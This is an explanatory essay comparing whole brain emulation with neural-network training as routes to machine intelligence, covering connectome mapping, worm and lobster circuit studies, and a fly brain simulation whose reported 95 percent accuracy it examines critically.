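# Copying Brains and Training Networks as Routes to Machine Intelligence

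## Copying a brain and training a network

Whole brain emulation and neural-network training are two ways of building an intelligent machine. In whole brain emulation, researchers scan a particular brain and write a computer model that should match its components and their causal dynamics closely enough to behave as that brain would. In neural-network training, engineers design an artificial neural network, a large mathematical function loosely inspired by nerve tissue, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the strengths of its connections until it does well on data or collects reward. Today's chatbots are trained networks. Nobody has yet completed an emulation of any animal, though several groups have built partial emulations. Some projects combine the two methods by copying an animal's wiring and training the rest of the model.

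Copying a brain means measuring a solution that evolution has already found, while training a network means searching for a new one. The methods also seem to differ in the motives they produce. A faithful copy of a dog's brain should want food as the dog does, but a trained network has no original from which to inherit appetites. How far these differences hold depends on what a brain scan records and what training leaves to the designer.

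### From tissue to connectome

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, depending on what it receives, sends its own. It usually signals with a spike, or action potential, which is an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels down a long fibre called the axon. At a synapse, the junction between the axon and another neuron, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which alters the flow of ions across the receiving cell's membrane. A synapse's sign is whether it makes the receiving neuron more likely to spike (excitatory) or less likely (inhibitory). Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, change how neurons and synapses respond, so the same wiring can behave differently. They tend to act more slowly and for longer than neurotransmitters, according to *The Neurotransmitters Involved in Drosophila Alcohol-Induced Behaviors*, which covers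 the chemistry of the fruit fly.

A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and by how many synapses. It can be written as a table with a row and a column for every neuron and a synapse count in each entry. Making one requires dead tissue. *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), an essay by Max Schons, the physician who led a recent survey of the field, describes four steps. Researchers cut the tissue into ultra-thin slices and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software then stacks the images and traces each cell through them, and people correct the places where the software has split a cell in two or merged it with a neighbour.

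Copying a brain involves electron microscopy because neurons can be close together without being connected. A light microscope can show an axon passing near another cell, but *Advanced Technologies for Local Neural Circuits in the Cerebral Cortex* explains that identifying a synapse with certainty requires seeing the release site on one membrane facing a thickened patch on the other, which only electron microscopy shows unambiguously. A newer technique swells the tissue with a polymer until light microscopes can resolve synapses, and Schons thinks it may be cheaper.

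Mapping even a small brain takes a great deal of labour. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* maps one female fly's brain and nerve cord, which meant collecting 7,010 slices and left some 160,000 neurons to proofread. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* covers about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. Staff watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, and five microscopes then ran for about six months and produced 2 petabytes of images.

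The finished map is much smaller than the data used to make it. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* describes the mapping of half of the centre of a fly's brain. The team started with 26 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and spent over 50 person-years on proofreading. The resulting graph has about 25,000 nodes and 3 million connections and fits into 26 megabytes, roughly a millionth of the size of the original data.

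Much of what that compression throws away presumably has no bearing on behaviour. But the images never captured some physiology that does affect behaviour, such as how easily each neuron fires, how strong each synapse is, and which neuromodulators reach it. Even the sign of a synapse is uncertain, since it depends on the transmitter that one cell releases and the receptors on the other. Electron micrographs don't directly show transmitters, so researchers infer them with machine-learning classifiers that examine a small volume of image around each synapse, as *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* describes. Copying a brain therefore involves machine learning from the start, both to trace cells and to assign signs to synapses.

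### What training leaves to the designer

An artificial neuron is far simpler than a cell. It multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a fixed function φ:

y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A positive weight corresponds roughly to an excitatory synapse and a negative weight to an inhibitory one. Schons estimates that the largest models of late 2025 had on the order of a trillion adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers, and it comes in three forms.

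The basic form is gradient descent on data. The designer defines a loss L(w), a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. The procedure computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves all the weights a small step downhill,

w ← w − η∇L(w)

where η is the step size, and it repeats this a great many times. For a language model the examples come from text. The network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the text itself supplies the right answer.

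Imitation applies the same procedure to a record of behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with what a demonstrator did in it, and the loss penalises departures from that action. The network may reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour through quite different internal processes, and it gets no guidance about situations the demonstrator never met.

In reinforcement learning, the network learns from rewards instead of right answers. It acts in an environment, a reward function written or chosen by the designer scores the results, and optimisation adjusts the weights to raise the expected total reward. In the simplest versions, actions that led to more reward than usual become more likely. Makers of commercial language models generally use all three methods, starting with prediction on a large amount of text, then imitation of sample answers, then reinforcement learning.

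The designer chooses the architecture (how many artificial neurons, in what arrangement), the data or environment, the loss or reward, and the settings of the optimiser. Optimisation produces the weights, and with them the method by which the network solves its problem. The designer has to foresee little of that method, as a phenomenon called grokking illustrates. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that a researcher discovered grokking after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday. A network that had long seemed only to memorise its examples abruptly began to handle new ones, using a general solution that no one had written into it. Networks typically become simpler internally when this happens.

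### Emulation, simulation and levels of detail

The definitions that brain copiers use go back to an Oxford workshop of 2007 and the roadmap that came out of it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which reproduces the internal causal dynamics behind those results at some suitable level of description. In symbols, suppose that a brain's state *x* changes with its input *I* according to a rule *f*, and that its output *O* depends on the state through *g*:

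x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state, rule *F* and readout *G* simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and a matching starting state, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if *F* is the same as the brain's rule *f*, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. No model could strictly meet these definitions for long, because brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until two runs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original brain might have done.

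Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. This is a thought experiment, since no emulation of a person exists, but it is well founded because a diary contains far less information than is needed to specify its writer's brain.

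Usage is looser in practice. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, Schons calls language models brain simulators "in a sense", because they replicate some human behaviour. In his essay of the same year, he says they are not, because their architecture differs from a brain's. Under the 2008 definition, a simulation only has to match behaviour, so the first statement is more accurate, although a model trained on the writing of millions of people doesn't match any particular brain.

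How deep a copy must go is the hardest question in the roadmap, which lists eleven levels of detail.

| Level | What the model represents |
| --- | --- |
| 1–2 | Abstract information processing; brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Populations of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | Spiking neurons, with firing properties and changing synaptic states |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages; states of modulation |
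| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7–9 | Proteins, gene expression, and the state and position of protein complexes |
| 10–11 | Single molecules; quantum interactions |

In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. The poll is weak evidence, and Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the question unresolved. A connectome alone supplies only the wiring for level 4, not the firing properties.

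Emulation at any of these levels works only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. The exact currents in a computer chip do not matter as long as each bit comes out as 0 or 1, so one can emulate a computer without modelling its electronics. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, so a model that leaves out the small scale gets the large scale wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect.

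They also distinguish two grades of success that will matter for motives. A species-generic emulation has the full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of its species. An individual emulation resembles one brain more than any other and retains most of that brain's memories and skills. Schons expects the first emulations to be species-generic, since researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many animals.

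The 2008 roadmap listed scanning, interpretation of the scan, and simulation as the requirements for emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues later listed recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and "emulation and embodiment", which means running the model and connecting it to a body and surroundings. The roadmap expressed the hope that a model's parameters could be estimated from the scan. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function directly from structure an unsolved problem, so researchers must also record living neurons and fit the model to the recordings.

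### Hanson's argument about cells and brains

Copying appeals largely because of the roadmap's hypothesis that emulating a brain requires a database of low-level facts and the rules by which the parts change from moment to moment, but little insight into how the whole produces thought. In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, the economist Robin Hanson builds on that idea to compare the difficulty of the two methods. He reasons that ordinary AI requires people to understand the entire brain well enough to make a working substitute for it, while emulation requires this only for the brain cell, and only for how the cell takes signals in, changes its internal state and sends signals out. Emulation also needs scans and fast computers, but the scan detail and computer speed required depend on how complicated the cell model has to be. Which method is easier therefore depends on whether the best model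 of a cell is simpler than the best substitute for a brain.

Hanson bets that it is. In the parts of the brain that scientists had managed to emulate, such as the first stages of sight and hearing, each cell's contribution looked simple. Whole brains look complex, and people do a very wide range of tasks. The artificial systems of his day did only a few of them.

Training a network doesn't require understanding cells or brains. Something has to find algorithms that can stand in for a brain's, but training can do that. The designer of a language model doesn't need to know how people parse a sentence, and neither does someone copying a brain. Researchers can also build an artificial network without understanding it. In 2015, before the current models existed, *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* noted that researchers know every connection in such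 a network, the dynamics of every unit, the training rule and the whole training history, and still have to ask what it would mean to understand the network. Ten years later, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* described the study of language models' internal workings as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little agreement on a framework.

Hanson's argument can still be made as a claim about which substitute is harder to find. The range of things a single trained network can now do is evidence against that claim, at least for people who want useful abilities. People who want a model of one particular brain cannot get it by training on text.

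Copying a brain also saves less work than it seems to. Sandberg and Bostrom write that brain emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", because researchers need theories to recognise which data are relevant and to test whether the model behaves as it should. Where measurements are missing, researchers adjust the unknown parameters until the model's neurons resemble recorded ones. The newer software for this relies on automatic differentiation, which engineers also use to compute gradients when training networks. Both approaches then involve optimisation, though copiers are trying to match a brain's recorded activity and engineers are trying to make a network succeed at a task.

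### Aeroplanes and cells

In *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, Tim Tyler points out that engineers did not learn to fly by scanning birds or make water filters by scanning kidneys. He takes this as a general reason to expect that machine intelligence will come first from design. He also attacks the analogy between emulating a brain and running old software on a new computer. Emulating old software is worthwhile because most of the complexity is in the program and little is in the emulator. In a brain, he argues, most of the complexity is in the fine structure and in the environment that shaped the whole, with no clear line between program and machine. This objection weakens the analogy more than it weakens the case for emulation itself. A scan of a mature brain would include whatever the environment had left there, so emulation could still work if the fine structure is simple enough to model,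 as Hanson bets it is.

Schons also uses the aeroplane to explain why a language model is not a copy of a brain. The model has the ability without the biology, as an aeroplane flies without feathers and muscles. On this reading, the comparison favours training for people who want a useful machine, but doesn't help those who want to understand how an animal's brain works. A system could also be a partial copy, with some of a brain's structures or algorithms but not others. In a 2012 *Nature* forum for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, to which Brooks also contributed, Demis Hassabis urged AI researchers to borrow the brain's algorithms and gave the grid cells that animals use in navigation as one possible source.

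The biologist Dennis Bray took a harder line in the same forum, arguing that silicon is fine for building ever more intelligent machines but that reproducing the human brain calls for other materials. A synapse contains hundreds of different proteins, and he thought it naive to represent one with a single line of code. Cells also store past experience in their chemical states. These facts suggest that a crude model will fail, but they do not quite show that the brain needs other materials. The remedy is a finer model, at level 6 or 7 of the roadmap's scale, which would take much more measurement and computing. The builder would need actual cells only if no level were fine enough. Hanson thinks that most of a cell's complexity serves purposes other than signalling, and that a model can leave it out. Neither he nor Bray had the data to settle the question. Zanichelli and colleagues propose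 to collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, flies and fish larvae, and to test which details a model can do without.

### How far each method had come by late 2026

Training was well ahead of copying. In the 2012 forum, a contributor could still cite a car's pedestrian detector, which had learned from millions of pictures, as a notable case of machine learning. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing tool whose network trained on thousands of human-verified reconstructions. Schons says it cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. In October 2026, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), which simulates the fly's nervous system, acknowledged using the language model Claude to generate portions of its source code. Machine learning helped people who copy brains in both cases, so it is hard to accept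 the claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that emulation is a pathway "independent of machine learning advances", though the same work is right that the two have different bottlenecks. The bottleneck for emulation is data. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) ranks the shortage of good experimental data above hardware and algorithms as a barrier. No one has recorded the spikes of more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, and the best recordings of the worm *C. elegans* cover about half of its neurons for a few minutes. Basic models of whole worm and fly brains exist, but a human emulation remains decades away even by Schons's optimistic estimate.

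### Three questions for any such machine

Because each method borrows so much from the other, a reader learns little about a machine from the label "copied" or "trained". The answers to three questions are more informative.

1. Where did the information in the system come from? A synapse count comes from an animal, and so from evolution and from that animal's life. A trained weight comes from data or reward. Many systems also contain numbers that someone guessed, and an interface, meaning the rules or trained parts that link a simulated brain to a simulated body's senses and muscles.
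2. What did its makers have to understand? It might be the physiology of a cell, the function of a circuit, or only how to set up a training run and tell whether it had worked.
3. Where did its motives come from? These include instincts, the behaviours and drives that an animal has without having learned them, and values, the ends that an agent pursues and the considerations it weighs when it chooses, learned or innate.

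The third, the source of the machine's motives, is the least settled. In a trained network, the obvious candidates are the reward, the demonstrations and the training text. A copied brain should keep the original's motives if the copy includes whatever produces them. But hunger and fear depend heavily on hormones and neuromodulators, which a connectome leaves out. Schons took up brain emulation hoping that machines with thought and behaviour taken directly from human brains would act more in line with human values. He now writes that he is less certain of this, given how fast AI is developing.

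## The nematode worm and the crab stomach circuit

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with about 300 neurons. Biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986, longer than for any other animal, but nobody can yet simulate a worm that does everything a real one does. Much of the difficulty comes from missing measurements. But experiments on the worm, and simulations of a far smaller circuit that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters, also show that wiring alone does not determine how a nervous system behaves.

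### Mapping the worm

White and colleagues published the first worm connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work. Zanichelli and colleagues recount that the team's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and couldn't handle the task, so the team traced the neurons through printed micrographs with coloured pens. Their map has about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that pass current directly between cells. It combined data from five worms: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* points out that a major gap remained in the nerve cord along the belly.

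In 2019 Cook and colleagues published new maps of both sexes, which corrected earlier errors and gave each connection a weight. The weight is based on how many consecutive slices a synapse spans, so it measures the synapse's size and is only a rough guide to its effect on the receiving cell. About ten worm connectomes now exist, and they differ more than one would expect of an animal known for its uniformity. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as many as 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age, although mostly the same neurons touch. Nobody yet knows how much these differences matter for a simulation.

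### OpenWorm and BAAIWorm

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal, from its ion channels up to its behaviour. It took its wiring from the 1986 map. Physiologists had recorded only a few of the worm's ion channels directly, so the project inferred other values from related channels in other species. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the simulated neurons drive the body, but the body sends no signals back. This virtual worm can make basic movements, but following a chemical or temperature gradient and learning remain goals.

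Zhao and colleagues introduced BAAIWorm in 2024, building on OpenWorm's cell shapes, synapse models and body. The simulated body and its surroundings send signals back to the neurons. The model has 136 neurons and 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings from real ones and derived values for the rest by functional group. They took the connections from a connectome but did not strictly require each synapse to behave as its transmitter would imply. An optimiser adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings of living worms. BAAIWorm is therefore a connectome-constrained network, in which the connections follow a connectome and training sets other parameters.

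The model fits the recordings only roughly. One test compares the correlation between each pair of neurons' activity in the model with the same correlation in the animal, and the mean squared error was 0.076. A typical pair is therefore off by about √0.076 ≈ 0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1. Some of the agreement must also come from the fitting itself.

The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as real worms do. When the builders removed its synapses or gap junctions, its forward movement got worse. This shows that the model needs connections, as almost any network would, but not that it needs the worm's particular wiring. Testing that would require comparing it with a rewired control, in which the connections are shuffled but each neuron keeps the same number of them.

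Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict how the neurons' activity would continue. Each trained network is a functional copy, meaning that it reproduces a brain's recorded activity without copying its connections. It has no body or senses, and its predictions hold for up to about 20 seconds. In the type of network that improved fastest, doubling the data divided the error by about 1.57, so the error fell roughly as D^(−0.65), where D is the amount of data. On that trend, thirty times as much data would reduce the error to about a ninth. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predictions nine times as long would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

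### Stimulating one neuron at a time

All these models rely on guessed or fitted values for how one neuron affects another. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured these effects directly. They engineered worms in which every neuron carried a protein that activates the cell under light, a calcium sensor that glows when the cell is active, and coloured markers that identify the cell. They then held each worm still under a microscope, aimed a pulse of light lasting a third to half a second at a single neuron, and recorded how the others responded. They targeted another neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm.

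From 113 worms they measured responses in 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these, or 6 percent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Pairs with a direct synapse passed more often than pairs without one, so the connectome carries information about function. But a second test, for the absence of a meaningful response, was passed by a large fraction of the directly wired pairs.

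Comparing these responses with synapse counts would be unfair to the connectome, because a signal can also reach a neuron by way of others. Randi and colleagues therefore built a simulation that took its connection strengths from the connectome, its signs from gene expression, and its timing from common assumptions. They stimulated the simulated neurons and compared the predicted responses *x* with the measured ones *y*, using a single scaling factor *m* for all pairs:

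R² = 1 − Σ(y − mx)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the average measured response. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, so it predicted the strength of responses less accurately than guessing the average, though it was better than chance at identifying which pairs would respond strongly.

One possible explanation is that the connectome has the right connections but the simulation gave them the wrong strengths or signs. The team tested this by fitting the strengths and signs to their own measurements, using only connections in the wiring diagram. Agreement with the measurements improved but remained poor. This suggests that something is missing from the diagram, but it doesn't rule out the first explanation, because the fit relied on simplifying assumptions.

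The experiment has weaknesses. The engineered worms crawled at about 0.02 millimetres per second during the treatment that switched on the light-sensitive protein, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, and their signals may differ too. The simulation's assumptions about timing could also be wrong. Randi and colleagues acknowledge both points. They reply to the second that some of the mismatch is visible without any simulation, for example in the wired pairs that don't respond.

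### Signals that bypass synapses

The diagram leaves out some chemical signaling. Neurons release neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids, from packages called dense-core vesicles. A neuropeptide can leave the cell far from any synapse, drift through the surrounding fluid, and act on any cell with a matching receptor. An electron micrograph can't show which cells have that receptor.

To find out how much peptide signaling contributes, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release dense-core vesicles. If peptides carry signals that the wiring diagram omits, signaling in the mutants should match the diagram better than signaling in normal worms does. It did, although the match was still poor. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but unresponsive in the mutants. They regard this as a minimum,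 since a pair that communicates both by synapse and by peptide would not show up.

The clearest case is a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. The simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. In normal worms all three responded strongly when the team stimulated RID, and in the mutants the responses shrank or vanished. The three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes between RID and these neurons run through single-contact synapses that appear in only one of four worm connectomes.

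Peptides can also reverse the effect a synapse appears to have. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because of a peptide. Peptides can also act quickly. In the worm, signals that depended on dense-core vesicles, which carry peptides, travelled about as fast as the rest, although neuroscientists usually think of peptides as adjusting a neuron's excitability over minutes. This speed may be limited to small animals, since diffusion takes longer across a larger brain.

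A second map, of chemical links, could in principle fill the gap. The worm has over 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors for them, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite work that has matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) assembled such links into a network. The network predicts which neurons can signal to each other, but experiments like Randi's are still needed to find out whether they do. As of September 2025, no worm simulation included neuropeptides, so existing models presumably lack much of what makes an unfed worm search for food and a fed one stop.

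Randi and colleagues also used the measured signals to build a simulation. For each responding pair of neurons, they calculated a kernel, a curve that converts the first neuron's activity over time into the second's. The simulation built from these kernels predicted which neurons would be active together in undisturbed worms better than the connectome-based simulation did. It includes peptide signals because the kernels capture one neuron's effect on another, however the signal travels.

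### One rhythm from many circuits

The wired connections also raise a difficulty, which is easiest to see in the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons in crabs and lobsters. Some of these neurons, whose wiring physiologists know well, generate the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire bursts in a fixed order. The pacemaker cells fire first and inhibit the other two groups. As the inhibition wears off, the LP cell rebounds with a burst, followed by the PY cells.

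Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, reduced the circuit to three model cells and seven synapses. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in the densities of their ion channels. They gave four of the synapses five possible strengths and the other three six, ranging from no effect at all to nearly complete control of the receiving cell. They then simulated every combination:

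5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits

To decide which of these circuits worked, they measured 15 features of the rhythm in recordings from 99 lobsters, such as its period and the length of each burst. They accepted a circuit if its value for every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average.

| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share of all circuits |
| --- | --- | --- |
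| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The successful circuits had little else in common. All 150 combinations of cells appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. Only the synapse from LP to PY almost always had to be weak, as it is in the animal. Prinz and colleagues also applied a stricter standard. They picked a circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and found 633 that matched it to within 10 percent on all 15 features, but most of the synapses in that group still varied over the full range.

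So a modeller who adjusts a circuit until it behaves correctly has probably not found the animal's own parameters. Any of the 452,516 circuits will reproduce the rhythm under ordinary conditions, but *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that disturbing such circuits can reveal differences between ones that had looked identical. A model with the wrong parameters, which is a simulation rather than an emulation in the 2008 roadmap's terms, may therefore fail when the temperature changes or a neuromodulator arrives.

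Circuits with the same synapses can also behave differently, which is more damaging to the hope of copying a brain from its wiring. Prinz and colleagues show circuits with identical synaptic strengths but different cells. One produces the correct rhythm, another fires its bursts in the wrong order, and in a third two of the cells fall silent. Even a perfect connectome, with the true strength of every synapse, would be identical for these circuits. A later simulation study of 100 such circuits, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, reports in its title that the rhythm tolerates changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own properties. If that holds for other circuits, a connectome records the properties to which a circuit is less sensitive.

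These are results about models, and a model circuit could work with parameters that no lobster has. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues therefore re-examined the conclusion in light of their own experiments. Evidence from living tissue gives the conclusion some support, since the density of a given ion channel in the same identified neuron can differ severalfold between animals. This variation is a problem for anyone who pools data from many animals, because Prinz and colleagues found that the rhythm depends on how the parameters are combined, so averaging two working circuits could produce one that fails.

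Researchers now search for all the parameter combinations that fit the data rather than just one. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* does this with a 31-parameter model of the same circuit in the crab *Cancer borealis*. The method trains an artificial neural network to estimate which combinations are consistent with a recording.

### How much recording must supplement the wiring

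If wiring is not enough, researchers also need to know how many neurons they must record. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, using two artificial networks. The "teacher" stands in for a nervous system whose connectome is known. The "student" has the same connections but different cell and synapse properties, and is trained to reproduce the teacher's activity. Because the teacher is fully known, the researchers can check whether the student has recovered its workings. They found that the connectome often did not determine the student's activity, even when the network had a specific task.

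A single neuron that excites itself illustrates the problem. Suppose that its activity changes from one moment to the next as

x(t+1) = g · w · x(t)

where *w* is the strength of its connection to itself and *g* is its excitability. A connectome might tell us that *w* is 1, but not what *g* is. If *g* is 0.8, the activity fades to about a tenth of its starting value in ten steps, and if *g* is 1.25 it grows about ninefold. Two successive recordings of *x* would settle the matter.

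In a larger network, recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity, according to a summary of Beiran's talk on the seminar site World Wide. This is probably because the connections between neurons are known, so a wrong value for an unrecorded cell disturbs the cells it feeds, some of which are recorded.

This is encouraging for people who want to copy brains, but it may not carry over directly to the worm. The student starts with all the teacher's connections, but a worm model built on a connectome lacks the ones that peptides make. Randi's team had recordings from nearly every neuron in the head and still could not match them well by adjusting the wired connections alone. A worm model probably needs the peptide connections as well as the recordings.

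### Whether any worm model is an emulation

No model of the worm's brain was complete by September 2025, when Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 percent of an animal's neurons, and BAAIWorm has about 45 percent. Some other models include every neuron but not the physiology. Some more recent work starts from measured signals. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* stimulates its simulated neurons one at a time and compares the responses with those in Randi's atlas, which is a harder test than producing a plausible crawl. But it covers only a core set of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. In 2026, Schons found no brain model of any species with all the components he considers necessary, which include hormones and other modulatory systems and changes in wiring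 with experience.

Critics of brain emulation often cite the worm, reasoning that if researchers have failed for decades to emulate 300 neurons, emulating billions is hopeless. Schons answers that the worm is unusually hard to record. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, its body coils into shapes that current software cannot follow, and the best recordings of freely moving worms capture less than a third of the neurons. This is a fair explanation of the delay, and a larger animal that holds still may be easier to record. But an emulation would still need the missing physiology. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating the worm's neurons to determine the input-output function of every one, which they expect to take thousands of hours of experiments.

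## The fly's nervous system run without training

The worm's wiring diagram was a poor predictor of how strongly its neurons respond to one another. Simulations of the fruit fly's much larger nervous system have done better, at least for behaviours whose circuits biologists already know. These simulations are untrained connectome models, which take their wiring from a connectome and have few or no parameters fitted to a task. One predicted which neurons make a fly extend its mouthparts. Another, linked to a simulated body, reached nearly every odour source in its arenas, but it used a hand-written steering rule.

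### The same equations for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the 127,400 neurons that proofreaders had finished in FlyWire, a public map of one adult female's brain. Every neuron in the model is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, one of the simplest descriptions of a spiking cell. Incoming signals push its voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level of −52 millivolts (mV), and the cell spikes if the voltage reaches −45 mV. If *u* is the voltage above rest, *g* is the synaptic input in mV and time is in milliseconds, then

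du/dt = (g − u) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

When an upstream neuron spikes, *g* jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by

Δg = s × n × 0.275 mV

where *n* is the number of synapses between the two cells and *s* is +1 if the upstream neuron is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. After a spike, the cell returns to rest and ignores its input for 2.2 milliseconds.

These numbers determine how much input a neuron needs. Suppose that *n* excitatory synapses act on a resting neuron at the same moment, so that *g* starts at g₀ = 0.275n. The solution is

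u(t) = (g₀ / 3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

which peaks after about 9 milliseconds at 0.157 of g₀, because most of the input has decayed before the voltage catches up. The neuron has to rise 7 mV to spike, so 0.157 × 0.275n must reach 7, which takes about 162 synapses. A single synapse raises the voltage by only 0.04 mV. An upstream neuron with fewer than 162 synapses onto its target can make it spike only by firing rapidly or together with others.

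Most of the constants came from earlier fly models and recordings, and the signs came from a classifier that predicts each neuron's transmitter. The model's one free parameter was the 0.275 mV per synapse. Shiu and colleagues chose this value so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive the motor neuron MN9 at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthparts. Because the value was chosen to produce this response, sugar activating MN9 in the model is not a significant finding. But a single value applied to every synapse can't determine which of the 127,400 neurons take part, which is what most of the team's tests measured. The sugar response also depended on the wiring. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real connectome, but in only 1 of 100 after the team shuffled the connection weights.

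### Predictions about feeding and grooming

Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight could activate MN9 on their own. The model was less accurate at predicting which neurons are necessary for feeding. Flies need five of the ten types to feed on sugar, but silencing these in the model reduced MN9's firing by more than 20 percent for only three of the five.

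Some of the predictions were about things nobody knew yet. One class of taste neuron, called Ir94e, was thought to attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model it inhibited MN9, though too weakly to block the response to strong sugar. To test this, Shiu and colleagues engineered flies in which light switches these neurons on. As predicted, the light made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to dilute sugar but did not stop them responding to concentrated sugar. They also tested neurons that respond to water. The model predicted that six types were necessary for proboscis extension to water and five were unnecessary, and experiments confirmed five of the six and four of the five.

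Grooming gave a more independent test, since the team had set the synaptic weight using the feeding circuit. Flies clean their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons there become active. Stimulating 147 of these neurons in the model activated the main cell types that experiments had linked to the behaviour. In the model, only one of two groups of touch neurons strongly activated a relay cell, although they make 103 and 78 synapses onto it respectively. Recordings from flies confirmed this difference. The second group also excites three neurons that seem to inhibit the relay cell, and silencing these three in the model allowed the second group to activate it.

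### What the 95 percent figure measures

Popular accounts often credit this model with 95 percent accuracy. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* quotes a description of the company Eon's virtual fly in which the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The figure probably comes from a screen of 106 cell types in the fly's feeding region. Shiu and colleagues used the model to predict whether activating each type would make MN9 fire, then checked the predictions by activating the same types in living flies.

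| | Proboscis segment lifted in flies | Did not lift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model predicted a lift | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lift | 4 | 91 |

The model predicted 101 of the 106 types correctly, or 95 percent. But only 14 types produced the movement, so answering "no" for every type would have scored 87 percent. A more informative result is that the model identified 10 of those 14, with one false alarm. Driving the neurons at 200 spikes per second instead of 50 produced five more false alarms.

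Shiu and colleagues report 91 percent agreement across the 164 predictions they could test, or 84 percent without the screen. These are good results for a model with one free parameter, but most of the predictions concern simple questions about two well-studied circuits. They are weak evidence that the model could produce a fly's behaviour in general.

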